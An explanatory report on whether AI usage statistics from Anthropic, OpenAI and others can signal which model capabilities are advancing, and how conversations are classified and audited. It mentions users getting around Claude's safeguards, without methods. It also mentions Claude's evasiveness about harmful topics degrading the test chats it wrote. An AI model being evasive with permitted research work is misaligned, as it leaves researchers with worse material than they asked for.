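# Usage Data as a Signal of Which AI Capabilities Are Advancing

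## What would it mean for usage to signal progress in a domain?

Usage data are records of what people and firms ask AI models to do. Developers publish them only as aggregate counts and shares. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both release these figures periodically, mainly as evidence about work and the economy. The figures might also indicate which kinds of work the models are getting better at.

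Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports how use of Claude Code, the company's tool for handing programming work to an AI agent, changed between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions in which people were mainly fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share for operating software (deploying, configuring, and monitoring it) rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis roughly doubled, to about 20%.

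It is less clear what this implies about the models. They may have written code with fewer bugs, or started catching their own mistakes along the way, so that work which once took a building session and a repair session now takes one, which Anthropic counts as building. Either would mean better models. But the users may have changed instead. Management, sales and legal occupations were the fastest-growing groups outside software, and they may bring different work. Programmers may also have moved their debugging into automated runs, which Anthropic left out of the study. Success rates rose over the period, which is consistent with better models but also with users who had learned what to ask for. The number of debugging sessions may even have risen while their share fell. If total sessions grew by a factor of more than 33/19, or about 1.74, there were more debugging sessions in April than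 in October.

### Ability, benchmarks and indicators

A capability domain is a kind of work, such as coding, legal drafting or mathematics, in which one can judge a model's ability separately from its ability elsewhere. Researchers usually judge it with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which they score models under the same conditions. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote from their own work. On a subset of 220 tasks, other experts compared unlabelled work from models and people. They rated the work of the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of cases. Since the tasks stay the same, a later model's higher score has few explanations besides greater ability, but the set-up also matters. A more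 careful prompt alone raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points.

The research organisation METR expresses a model's ability as a length of time. It pays skilled people to attempt software tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve to each model's successes and failures against those times. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives a 50% probability of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works alone, and that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

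In economics, a leading indicator is a series, such as building permits, that tends to move before output does. Here it means a measure that changes before the thing it tracks becomes visible by other means. Anthropic and OpenAI appear to disagree about whether usage is one. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the paper that began Anthropic's Economic Index, presented usage as a source of "leading indicators" of AI's future impact. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI classed usage patterns as "lagging indicators", on the grounds that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread after their invention. They proposed measuring ability directly.

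Both can be right, because usage may lag ability and still lead GDP. A model has to be able to do a task before people can rely on it for that task, and many people have to rely on it before wages or output shift. Anthropic has since used "leading indicator" only in the economic sense. In January 2026 it called a new set of usage measures a leading indicator of "potential economic impacts". In October, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) applied the term to the company itself, as an early case of how AI might reorganise work elsewhere.

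People cannot use a model successfully for a task until it has the ability the task requires. Usage can therefore be an early signal of model progress only if it changes before benchmark scores do, or in areas that have no benchmark.

### Why someone has to choose where to look

Models improve unevenly, so one benchmark can't measure progress in every domain. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 found rapid gains, especially in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation, alongside failures at some seemingly simple tasks, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. This pattern is commonly called "jagged". METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model that can replace days of human work in one domain may replace only minutes in another.

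The unevenness also appears among similar tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes areas of high competence next to areas of high error, where a small change in phrasing or formatting can flip the result. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. A single score for "consulting" would hide this difference by averaging over both kinds of task.

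Researchers cannot test everything, so they choose what to test. Patwardhan and colleagues began with the sectors that contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each, they took the five occupations with the largest total pay among those whose tasks were at least 60% digital. This sensible rule excludes manual labour by design. They also excluded work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or dealing with other people. The time that testing takes narrows the choice further. A single expert comparison took over an hour on average, and METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and does not evaluate every model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, acknowledges that those benchmarks are still far from covering the full range of economically useful tasks.

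Usage data could help here even if it measures ability badly. Evaluators could use a rough sign that something has changed in, say, tax work to decide where to build the next test.

### From ability to record

For a new ability to appear in usage data, five things have to happen:

ability → product → discovery → adoption → count

For usage to signal progress in a domain, a model must gain a new ability, a product must offer it, users must learn about it and use it in their work, and a classifier, usually an AI model itself, must assign their requests to the right category. Problems at any of these steps can delay the signal or prevent it from appearing.

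Usage depends on the product as well as the model. The chat service that Handa and colleagues studied produced only text, so fashion designers and others who need images had little reason to use it, however much the model understood about clothes. Products also shape how people work. Among people who wanted a blog post or article, Anthropic (2026) found that the median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and Cowork products (Cowork is Anthropic's agent for longer tasks), while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. Stronger models in Claude Code could explain some of that gap, but across outputs generally, the difference in delegation persisted when Anthropic compared sessions on the same model.

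Users are slow to discover new capabilities because AI abilities are jagged, which makes it hard to infer what a model does well. They may keep asking for what worked last time. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reports a possible example. Anthropic's Fable 5 beat the older Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of hard programming tasks, yet developers who had the newer model did not merge more work into their projects. The proposed explanation, which is partly conjecture, is that developers were giving it tasks the older model could already do. The evidence on model upgrades is also mixed. The same paper cites earlier research in which contributions to open-source Python packages rose after a 2022 upgrade of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and another study in which each year of model progress cut task time by about 8%. Still, the Fable 5 case shows how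 a real gain in ability can have little visible effect on the work people complete.

Adoption depends partly on factors unrelated to the model. Forecasters had expected heavy use in healthcare, but Handa and colleagues did not find it in their data from December 2024 and January 2025. They found more scientific use than the forecasts implied. Their suggested reasons for such gaps include implementation costs, regulation and how ready organisations are to change. Benchmarks would not measure these factors, and each could keep usage flat for years while the model's ability improves.

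The way usage is counted can also hide new uses. Handa and colleagues sorted conversations into O\*NET tasks, the work tasks listed in a US government database of occupations. The database is static, so it has no category for new kinds of work that AI creates. Their privacy rules also removed any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts, so a use known only to a few early users is left out when it would be most informative. By June 2026, so much activity had moved from chat to long agent sessions that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used Anthropic's models, and the company rebuilt its methods.

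Measured usage can fall even as a model improves. Anthropic expects that tasks may move from chat to the API, the interface through which firms build a model into their own software, as those tasks become reliable. Chat data alone would then show declining use for tasks the model had learned to do well.

### The case for usage data

Despite these limitations, one reason to look at usage is its breadth. O\*NET holds nearly 20,000 task statements, and Anthropic's sample from November 2025 included about 3,000 distinct work tasks on its chat service, more than twice the number of tasks in GDPval. Nobody had to choose those 3,000 tasks in advance. The coverage is thin in places, though, since the ten most common tasks made up 24% of the sample.

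The argument most relevant to capability is that usage can reveal things nobody thought to test. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) introduced the software that Anthropic uses to group private conversations by topic without having people read them. They argued that benchmarks and similar assessments "can only test for issues we think to look for", whereas grouping requests from the bottom up might reveal "unknown unknowns". The uses it found included dream interpretation, soccer analysis and running Dungeons & Dragons games. When Anthropic launched a feature that let Claude operate a computer, it used the same software to look for emergent capabilities and harms that its own tests might have missed, according to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). The unusual uses are weaker evidence of capability than they may seem, because a request for dream interpretation shows that someone wants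 it but not whether the model does it well.

Millions of users trying things may reveal capabilities that a model's developer doesn't know about. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave the general version of this argument when the Economic Index launched in 2025. In Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, he said that "you don't know the full scope of the capabilities" of the systems being released, whereas carmakers know how fast their cars go. A year later, the International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Computer Weekly, said that the way models acquire new capabilities is often difficult to predict "even for developers".

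Users also have something at stake. Someone with a deadline who keeps using a model for contract summaries has judged it worth spending time or money on. Some evidence suggests that such choices follow ability. Handa and colleagues compared two Claude models on the same service and found that people favoured Claude 3.5 Sonnet for coding, where outside evaluations also rated it strongly, and the older Claude 3 Opus for creative and educational work. The agreement between usage and evaluations is encouraging, but the two are not independent, because users also consult benchmarks when they pick a model, and some of those programmers may have chosen Sonnet because of its scores.

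Developers mostly publish usage data for other reasons. Handa and colleagues wanted to give policymakers "crucial lead time" before AI changes work. When OpenAI (2026) launched Signals, a regular series on ChatGPT, it said that decision makers were relying on speculation and anecdote. It promised an early view of where "interest and activity" are shifting, which is a more modest aim than tracking ability. Tamkin and colleagues listed competitive pressure as a reason not to publish, since rivals can learn about a company's customers from usage figures. Outsiders therefore see what a few firms decide to release. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that the analyses labs publish often answer the labs' own questions rather than those of outside researchers.

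### Three claims

"Usage is a signal of capability" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Here, U is a domain's usage share, the percentage of sampled conversations or requests in that domain, and A is the models' ability in it.

The usefulness claim is that where the level of U is high, the level of A is high enough to make the models worth using. It is the easiest claim to defend. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of the conversations that Handa and colleagues classified, against roughly 4% of US employment, and it would be strange if models were no use for programming. But that share also reflects Claude's popularity with programmers. A useful capability also isn't necessarily an important one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that research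 sessions clustered around data analysis, while the scientists Anthropic surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to results.

The improvement claim is that if usage in a domain changed between two dates, the models' ability in that domain rose between them. To believe this, one has to rule out changes in the users, the products' features and prices, and the way the classifier counts usage. One also needs a reason to expect usage to move in a particular direction, because better models could plausibly reduce the share of debugging and increase the share of some newly feasible task. The relation is also unlikely to be smooth, since usage should respond most when models become good enough at a task to be worth using. A model that goes from hopeless to poor at drafting contracts will attract few lawyers, and one that goes from excellent to superb may attract few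 more.

The forecasting claim is that a movement in U precedes a rise in A. The chain above runs from ability to usage, so this claim needs another mechanism. Perhaps enthusiasts bring tasks to models before the models can do them reliably, or developers train hardest on what customers already ask for. The claim also needs a dated record in which shifts in usage preceded measured gains, with false alarms counted too. Handa and colleagues came close to this claim when they wrote that tracking usage "helps identify sectors approaching technological inflection points", but their data covered only two months and could not test it.

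## How are private conversations turned into task statistics, and who can check them?

Testing whether usage tracks ability requires usage shares that are comparable from month to month. Developers produce these shares by having a language model assign each conversation in a sample to a category. If the model misclassifies conversations, or starts classifying them differently, the published shares can change even though people's requests have not. Few people can find these mistakes because the conversations are private.

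### From a conversation to a cluster

Tamkin and colleagues described Anthropic's system, Clio, in 2024, and the company has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. For its January Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) randomly sampled one million conversations from 13 to 20 November 2025 on the free and individual paid plans of Claude.ai, its chat service, then removed those flagged as possible safety violations. It also took one million records from API traffic, each containing one prompt and one reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. Because Anthropic samples conversations rather than people, a heavy user can count many times.

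Next, the software answers a set of questions about each conversation, which Anthropic calls facets. Ordinary code can answer some of them, such as how many turns the conversation had. For others, such as what task the user wanted done, Claude reads the conversation and writes a short answer. Tamkin and colleagues give an example from WildChat, a public collection of chats, in which someone asked in broken English how to reduce the load on a graphics processor (GPU) while training a language model. Claude summarised this as a request for code or guidance on reducing GPU consumption during fine-tuning. The software then groups conversations using these summaries, so any detail Claude left out is lost.

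The software converts each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then groups the embeddings with an algorithm called k-means. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, which can be many thousands. The algorithm places k centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversation types as a continuum rather than separate clumps, so some borders between groups are arbitrary.

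Claude then reads a sample of summaries from each group, or cluster, writes a title and description for it, and arranges the clusters under broader headings. The GPU question went into a cluster about developing large language models, then under a heading about machine-learning algorithms, and finally under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". A question about which everyday concepts are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real" ended up under the same top heading. Following a capability domain usually requires the lower levels, because the top level alone doesn't show whether people were bringing Claude more machine learning or more metaphysics.

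Several steps protect privacy. Claude is instructed to leave private details out of both the summaries and the cluster descriptions. The software drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a model reads the finished descriptions and removes any that still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running the whole process on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, nearly all of it for the first reading.

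### How accurate the clusters are

Tamkin and colleagues first checked the steps by hand. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main failures were in summaries of long conversations on several topics, where Claude left out some of the requests. The reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. For example, a request to analyse a stock was placed in a cluster about business case studies.

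To test the whole process on conversations whose topics they already knew, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 chats in 15 languages, spread over 20 broad categories. The software grouped the chats into small clusters and assigned each cluster to the best-fitting category. It placed 94% of the chats correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy stayed above 92% in every language. On a separate set of chats about harmful topics, accuracy was 84%. The researchers attributed part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also made the test chats worse.

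These results are good enough for describing broadly what people do with Claude, but they give less support for tracking a small domain over time. Real requests are probably messier than chats written by Claude, and 20 broad categories are much easier to tell apart than thousands of narrow ones. The same error rate also distorts a small category more than a large one. If the misplaced 6% were spread evenly over the 19 wrong categories, a category with a true share of 0.1% would receive about 0.32% of all traffic by mistake and show up at 0.41%. If its true share doubled to 0.2%, the measured share would rise to only 0.50%, an increase of less than a quarter. Real mistakes probably collect in neighbouring categories, so some small categories would contain almost no misplaced chats and others would contain mostly misplaced ones.

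An automated auditor scored material from 5,000 conversations on a five-point scale, based on how narrowly the material could identify a person or group. The auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. On a test set of 1,237 examples, the auditor was right 98% of the time.

### O\*NET tasks and OpenAI's labels

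Clusters can show a use that nobody listed in advance, but they don't correspond to occupations. To link usage to jobs, developers match conversations to O\*NET. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares three developers' methods. Anthropic's researchers arranged the O\*NET tasks in a three-level hierarchy so that Claude can place each conversation without considering every task statement at once. Microsoft studied about 200,000 conversations with its Copilot assistant and had GPT-4o choose the best-fitting "Intermediate Work Activity", an O\*NET category broader than a single task. OpenAI uses the same categories with GPT-5 mini as the classifier, and reports the results at a still broader level.

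An O\*NET match identifies the kind of work but not its difficulty. As Anthropic points out, a "debugging" task could be a small fix to one function or a major rework of a whole codebase. If models had progressed from the small fix to the rework between two reports, debugging's share of use could have stayed the same. The matching also describes all use in terms of jobs, even when it has nothing to do with a job. In November 2025, 15% of Claude.ai conversations fell under educational instruction and library occupations. Most of these involved help with coursework and review or preparing teaching materials, so the figure is not a count of teachers' work.

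For its main series, OpenAI uses a language model to give each sampled ChatGPT message one of 23 fixed labels, such as translation or computer programming, and groups these labels into seven topics. OpenAI also separates work from non-work messages, and sorts messages into "asking" for information or advice, "doing", where the user wants ChatGPT to perform a task, and "expressing", which is neither. The third version of its Signals data, released on 26 October 2026, covers one million consumer messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). The sample leaves out business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

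OpenAI publishes its classifier's instructions, and Rijo reports that they are the same ones it used in its original 2025 study. Keeping the same instructions makes the data easier to compare across months than clusters that the software redraws each time. However, a new kind of request can appear only under an existing label. If people started using ChatGPT to check mathematical proofs by computer, the data might show a little more "mathematical calculation" or "computer programming", with no sign that the use was new.

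The two companies also use different units. Anthropic's Claude.ai figures are based on conversations, while those in Signals are based on messages, each of which is a single prompt. If 10 out of 100 conversations are about code and contain 20 messages each, and the other 90 contain two messages each, coding makes up 10% of the conversations but 200 of the 380 messages, or 53%. If better models then needed fewer corrections, and the coding conversations shrank to five messages each, coding's share of messages would fall to 22% despite the progress, while its share of conversations would stay at 10%.

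OpenAI uses differential privacy, which adds carefully measured random noise to published statistics so that nobody can identify an individual from them. Tamkin and colleagues found such formal guarantees hard to apply to Clio because its output is descriptive text, so they relied on several layers of checks instead.

Google released its own study, ATLAS, in July 2026. It covers 15 million conversations across products including the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google's search engine and the Gemini API (Nordqvist, 2026, *What Google's new AI study tells us*). Because developers' studies differ in their units, categories and products, a gap between two developers' coding shares is weak evidence of whose model is better at coding.

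### Uses too small to publish

New uses start small, so minimum cluster sizes can hide early signs of a capability. In the January 2026 report, Anthropic published a request cluster only if it held at least 500 conversations from at least 250 accounts. In a sample of one million conversations, 500 is 0.05%, so a use below that share could not appear as its own cluster.

Take a use that accounts for 0.01% of traffic, or about 100 conversations in the sample, and suppose its share doubles every three months. After t months its share is 0.01% × 2^(t/3). It reaches the minimum when

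2^(t/3) = 5, so t = 3 × log₂ 5 ≈ 7 months.

The gap between samples and the time taken to publish add to this delay. Anthropic sampled in August 2025 and then in November, and published the November results eight weeks after sampling ended. If a use passed 0.05% just after one sample, the next sample would come about three months later, and the report about two months after that. The use could therefore first appear in published data a year after it stood at 0.01%.

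The minimum number of accounts can extend the delay further. If enthusiasts each contribute ten conversations to the sample, 500 conversations come from only 50 accounts. The use would need 2,500 conversations, or 0.25% of the sample, to reach 250 accounts, which would take nearly 14 months at the same rate of growth. This pattern is plausible for a new ability, since a small group who find that it works may use it constantly.

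The minimum for O\*NET tasks is far lower, at 15 conversations, or 0.0015% of the same sample. But it doesn't help identify new uses, because the classifier puts each one under whichever existing task fits best. The clusters can show new uses, but only once they are fairly common.

A larger sample would help with early detection because the minimum is a number of conversations, not a percentage. In a sample of ten million, 500 conversations would be 0.005%, and the use in the example would meet that part of the test immediately. At the 2024 cost per conversation, a basic run of that size would cost about $4,900. However, Anthropic intends to raise the minimum number of users substantially for future studies with outside researchers, to strengthen privacy. If a use doubles every three months, each doubling of the minimum delays its detection by another three months.

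Anthropic itself can see rarer uses. Tamkin and colleagues explain that, for safety investigations, the company runs the software without the minimum sizes, and authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. These staff might notice a use that makes up 0.01% of traffic, but they would be looking for abuse rather than for progress in an area such as tax law.

### Errors in the reading

Anthropic has acknowledged several errors that the privacy thresholds do not fix. Claude's answers depend on how researchers word a question, and a badly worded one can miscategorize conversations. Anthropic says its own teams revise their questions many times over several weeks to deal with this. The researchers cannot read the underlying conversations, so they may not notice when an answer is wrong.

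Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) recommends including a "nothing notable" option when researchers ask Claude the same question about every conversation. Without that option, if researchers ask about each user's attitude to running, Claude might report that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running, because they seem to prefer sitting still. Similarly, if researchers ask what went wrong in every conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them.

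Cluster names can also make ordinary conversations look worse than they were, because the naming instructions encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly. This helps safety staff find abuse, but legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats may become "overconfidence". Judging how well Claude handles legal questions from such names would give too bleak a picture. Anthropic advises against using them to measure how common a problem is.

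The clusters are unstable. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and small variations in Claude's summaries can split one topic across several clusters. The software may also merge clusters that are too small to publish, so that unrelated activities share a description. If a cluster about contract drafting grew from 0.2% to 0.3% between two reports, lawyers might have found Claude more useful, or the cluster might have expanded to include requests about leases. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common a use is, and clusters for seeing what each category contains.

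Even when the boundaries between clusters are stable, each conversation goes into only one cluster. Anthropic estimated that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations in May 2026 covered several topics. If someone spent most of a conversation on a business plan and then had Claude check the tax treatment, the conversation might count only under business plans. This would hide new abilities that people first try out in passing.

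The 2024 accuracy figures apply to questions about a conversation's topic, and Anthropic warns against citing them for questions in which Claude judges a model's behaviour or a user's emotions. Anthropic separately checked the measures it introduced in January 2026, which include task success and how much autonomy users give Claude. It compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of chats that users had submitted with feedback, and used internal and synthetic data for the API. It revised or discarded the measures that did badly and called the rest "directionally accurate". This is enough to support a claim that one group of tasks is harder than another, but not to put much confidence in the exact figures.

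Comparisons over time are also harder when the model that classifies the conversations changes. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 for its August 2025 data and Sonnet 4.5 for November. Over the same three months, the share of "directive" conversations, in which a user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, fell from 39% to 32%. Anthropic suggested that new product features had encouraged people to work more collaboratively. It also noted that different classifiers can give different results, although it had found these effects to be modest. Having both models classify the same conversations would show how much of the seven-point fall came from the change of classifier. Keeping the old model would avoid the problem, but that model would become increasingly outdated and might misclassify tasks that have only just become possible.

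### What outside researchers could check

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of its data: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. The work began in February, and Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data. Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted.

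Stanford, Oxford and METR each wrote the questions they wanted Claude to answer. Anthropic staff gave technical advice, and its legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions. Anthropic then ran each group's questions on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford and Oxford samples came from Claude.ai. METR wanted to estimate how much time successive models save programmers, and its sample came from Claude Code and spanned a model release. The samples excluded business and API customers. The researchers received cluster descriptions and counts and never saw a conversation. Anthropic paid for the runs.

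The agreements let Anthropic review the groups' work for only four things: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. Otherwise the groups could publish what they liked, including findings inconvenient for Anthropic. They shared drafts after about 60 days, and Anthropic asked for some corrections to their descriptions of how the tool works. Anthropic has published the exact outputs it gave the groups, so other researchers can reanalyse the counts.

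Before each full run, the groups tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the conversations themselves. This caught some problems, but WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well in the trial produced misleading categories in the full run. Anthropic removed the results of one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had led to misleading descriptions. It is hard to know whether other questions had less obvious problems.

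Anthropic staff read every cluster before passing it to the researchers. They altered or removed descriptions of how users had got around Claude's safeguards, but passed on most descriptions of what those users had been trying to do. The changes affected 1.9% of clusters for Stanford (4.28% of conversations), 3.33% for Oxford (3.85%) and 1.8% for METR (2.96%), not counting the question removed from Oxford's results. These shares are small, and Anthropic told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why. The changes could still affect conclusions about capability in a domain such as cybersecurity, where a description of a successful workaround may also be evidence of what the model can do.

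Anthropic gave the clusters to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London for the privacy audit. The auditors had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available on request, to try to identify users or otherwise break Anthropic's privacy rules. They did not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description contained distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, since many unrelated people used the project, but it is the reason for the planned increase in minimum cluster sizes.

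The audit gives good reason to think that the published clusters protect users, but it didn't test whether Claude had classified their conversations correctly. The three research groups couldn't test this on Claude's traffic either. Stanford's researchers, for example, found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of the conversations, more than earlier research had suggested. That finding depends on Claude's judgement of what counts as consequential, and the researchers couldn't reread the conversations to see whether they agreed.

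The pilot was also poorly suited to tracking change over time, because each study drew its own sample from a short period. Testing whether usage changes before other measures of capability do would require studies that follow usage for longer, and Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its privacy assumptions before supporting those. Anthropic also found the pilot slow and demanding to run, and has not yet decided how far it can expand.

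### Public and donated conversations

AI researchers complain that companies "only release the data they want us to see", as Guo puts it in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. One of them, Anka Reuel of Stanford, told Guo that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which tries to provide one. It combines 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets, all collected with users' consent between 2023 and 2025. About 5,000 people took part, using 52 models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

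The Observatory can compare models from different companies, which no company's own report does, but it is too small to track most capability domains. It has fewer than 500 conversations per model on average, and a use that made up 0.05% of the whole collection would appear in only about 12 conversations. The datasets it combines also gathered their users in different ways.

WildChat is much larger. Its creators offered free access to chatbots to people who agreed to have their conversations collected. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes a first release of 1,039,785 transcripts from April 2023 to May 2024, mostly with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. An extended release runs to July 2025 and, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), includes the full text of each conversation along with its model, time, language and country. That study sorted 37,845 Australian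 conversations into categories that match OpenAI's, which shows that other researchers can reuse a published classification scheme. Researchers could also run a single classifier over the whole period, so that changes in the classifier don't affect the trend, and read the conversations behind any surprising result.

The people who use a free research chatbot aren't typical, though. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat, one of the largest categories consisted mostly of requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. They also analysed LMSYS-Chat-1M, one million conversations from a website where people could try different models, and found many attempts to test the models' limits. Coding made up 15–25% of conversations in both datasets, but much of the rest differed from conversations on Claude.ai.

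*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) reports that the open model Vicuna received the most conversations because it was the site's default. If a developer published the same figure without that explanation, readers might take it as evidence that users preferred Vicuna. *ShareChat* (2025) notes that conversations in public logs tend to be short, which makes them less informative about long tasks, and that people who agree in advance to share their chats may choose what to ask with that in mind.

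Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* uses donated conversations instead. A panel of 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, and the researchers have analysed 3.4 million of them. Because these people were using the ordinary product, the data should be closer to everyday use than WildChat is. In principle, researchers can also use a panel to tell whether existing users have changed their habits or new users have arrived with different ones. However, the panel includes only volunteers in one country using one company's product.

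In the Rutgers results, the measured share of health conversations also depended heavily on the classifier's instructions. When a model chose one main subject for each conversation from a list of 28, health and medicine made up 10.2% of conversations. When a classifier checked every conversation for health content, including emotional support, the figure was 22%. If a developer switched from the first definition to the second between two reports, the share of health conversations would appear to more than double.

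## What do people hand to models, and how has the mix changed since 2025?

People use Claude for programming more than for anything else, while they use the consumer version of ChatGPT mostly for advice, information and help with writing. The mix on both has shifted since early 2025, but on Claude most occupation groups' shares of usage have changed by only a few percentage points, and some of those changes have reversed.

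### Claude, sample by sample

Anthropic has published six editions of its Economic Index, the first in February 2025 and the latest in June 2026. In the table, "computing" means O\*NET's computer and mathematical occupations, "education" means educational instruction and library work, and "office" means office and administrative support. "Top ten" is the combined share of the ten most common O\*NET tasks. The API figures start in August 2025, when Anthropic began tracking business use.

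| Sampled | Published | Claude.ai: computing | Claude.ai: education | Claude.ai: top ten | API: computing | API: office | API: top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024–Jan 2025 | Feb 2025 | 37% | 9% | 21% | – | – | – |
| Mar 2025 | Mar 2025 | 40% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Aug 2025 | Sept 2025 | 36% | 12% | 23% | 44% | 10% | 28% |
| 13–20 Nov 2025 | Jan 2026 | 34% | 15% | 24% | 46% | 13% | 32% |
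| 5–12 Feb 2026 | Mar 2026 | 35% | – | 19% | – | – | 33% |
| Spring 2026 | June 2026 | about 30% | – | – | – | – | – |

Computing tasks peaked at 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025, then settled at about a third. Education's share rose steadily through 2025, the clearest trend of any group. Anthropic reported in January that one task, modifying software to correct errors, accounted for 6% of Claude.ai conversations in November and one in ten API records. API requests mostly run without a person steering them, so Anthropic took the rise in office work among them as a sign that firms were automating routine jobs such as managing email, processing documents and scheduling.

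The spring 2026 figure is only a rough guide. Anthropic gave it in passing, while comparing survey respondents' occupations with the work people bring to Claude. By then the company had also replaced one-week samples with continuous sampling, so some of the drop from 35% may come from the new method.

The February 2026 figures are inconsistent. Anthropic put computing at 35% of Claude.ai conversations, one point below August, but also stated that the share had fallen by 18% since August, which would take it from 36% to about 30%. The same sentence gives a 14% rise on the API, which would take computing there from 44% to about 50%, but this figure is hard to rely on when the 18% fall doesn't fit the series.

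The shares of smaller task groups have both risen and fallen. Science grew from about 6% to about 7% of Claude.ai conversations by August 2025, but by November its share had fallen on both Claude.ai and the API. Arts, design and media had declined in each earlier edition, then rose in November because of more copyediting and fiction. Management tasks rose from 3% to 5% of Claude.ai traffic by February 2026, and in June Anthropic put them at 4% of sessions. A change of one or two percentage points between editions is therefore weak evidence of any trend, including one in ability.

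The February 2026 drop in the top-ten share is larger, at five points in three months. Anthropic attributes part of it to coding moving from Claude.ai to the API. But computing as a whole did not lose share on Claude.ai between those two samples, so any such move must have affected the most common coding tasks more than the rest. People's reasons for using Claude.ai also changed. Coursework fell from 19% of conversations to 12% and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, while work stayed at about 46%.

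In the API request clusters, two kinds of automated work at least doubled their share between November and February: sales outreach, which includes researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, and trading, where software built on Claude monitored markets and proposed investments. Both increases would probably be hard to see in O\*NET shares, because they would be counted with older uses in sales, finance and office occupations.

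### How much of each occupation appears

Usage shares show where use is concentrated. Anthropic also measures how widely use has spread, by counting the occupations in which people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks listed in O\*NET. An occupation with 20 listed tasks qualifies once five have appeared in the data. In the first edition, Handa and colleagues found that about 36% of occupations qualified. By November 2025, 49% did.

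The two numbers are not quite comparable, because Anthropic describes the later one as cumulative. A task that appeared in any edition stays on the list, so the figure can never fall, and rare tasks have another chance to be counted with every sample. Suppose a sample contains an average of 12 conversations about a task, and Anthropic counts the task only if there are at least 15. With ordinary random variation, the task has about a 23% chance of being counted in one sample and a 64% chance of being counted in at least one of four. Some of the rise from 36% to 49% could therefore have happened with no change in what people were asking for.

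The cumulative figure barely moved in February 2026. The new sample gave rare tasks another chance to appear, but almost every task in it had already appeared in an earlier sample. Anthropic had released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, three months before, and released Opus 4.6 at about the time of sampling. The small increase may mean that Opus 4.5 did not make many new kinds of work possible. But people could also have been using it for harder versions of tasks already on the list, which this measure would not register. Or the remaining tasks may be mostly physical, and a better language model does not help much with those.

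The measure also doesn't show how many workers use Claude, or for how much of their day. A task counts even if it appears in only a few conversations per million, and those conversations may come from students or hobbyists rather than people in the occupation.

### What people take away

For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic added a classifier that labels each chat and Cowork conversation by what the company calls its artifact, the main thing Claude produced. The classifier has more than 30 categories, and about 93% of conversations produced something that fit one of them.

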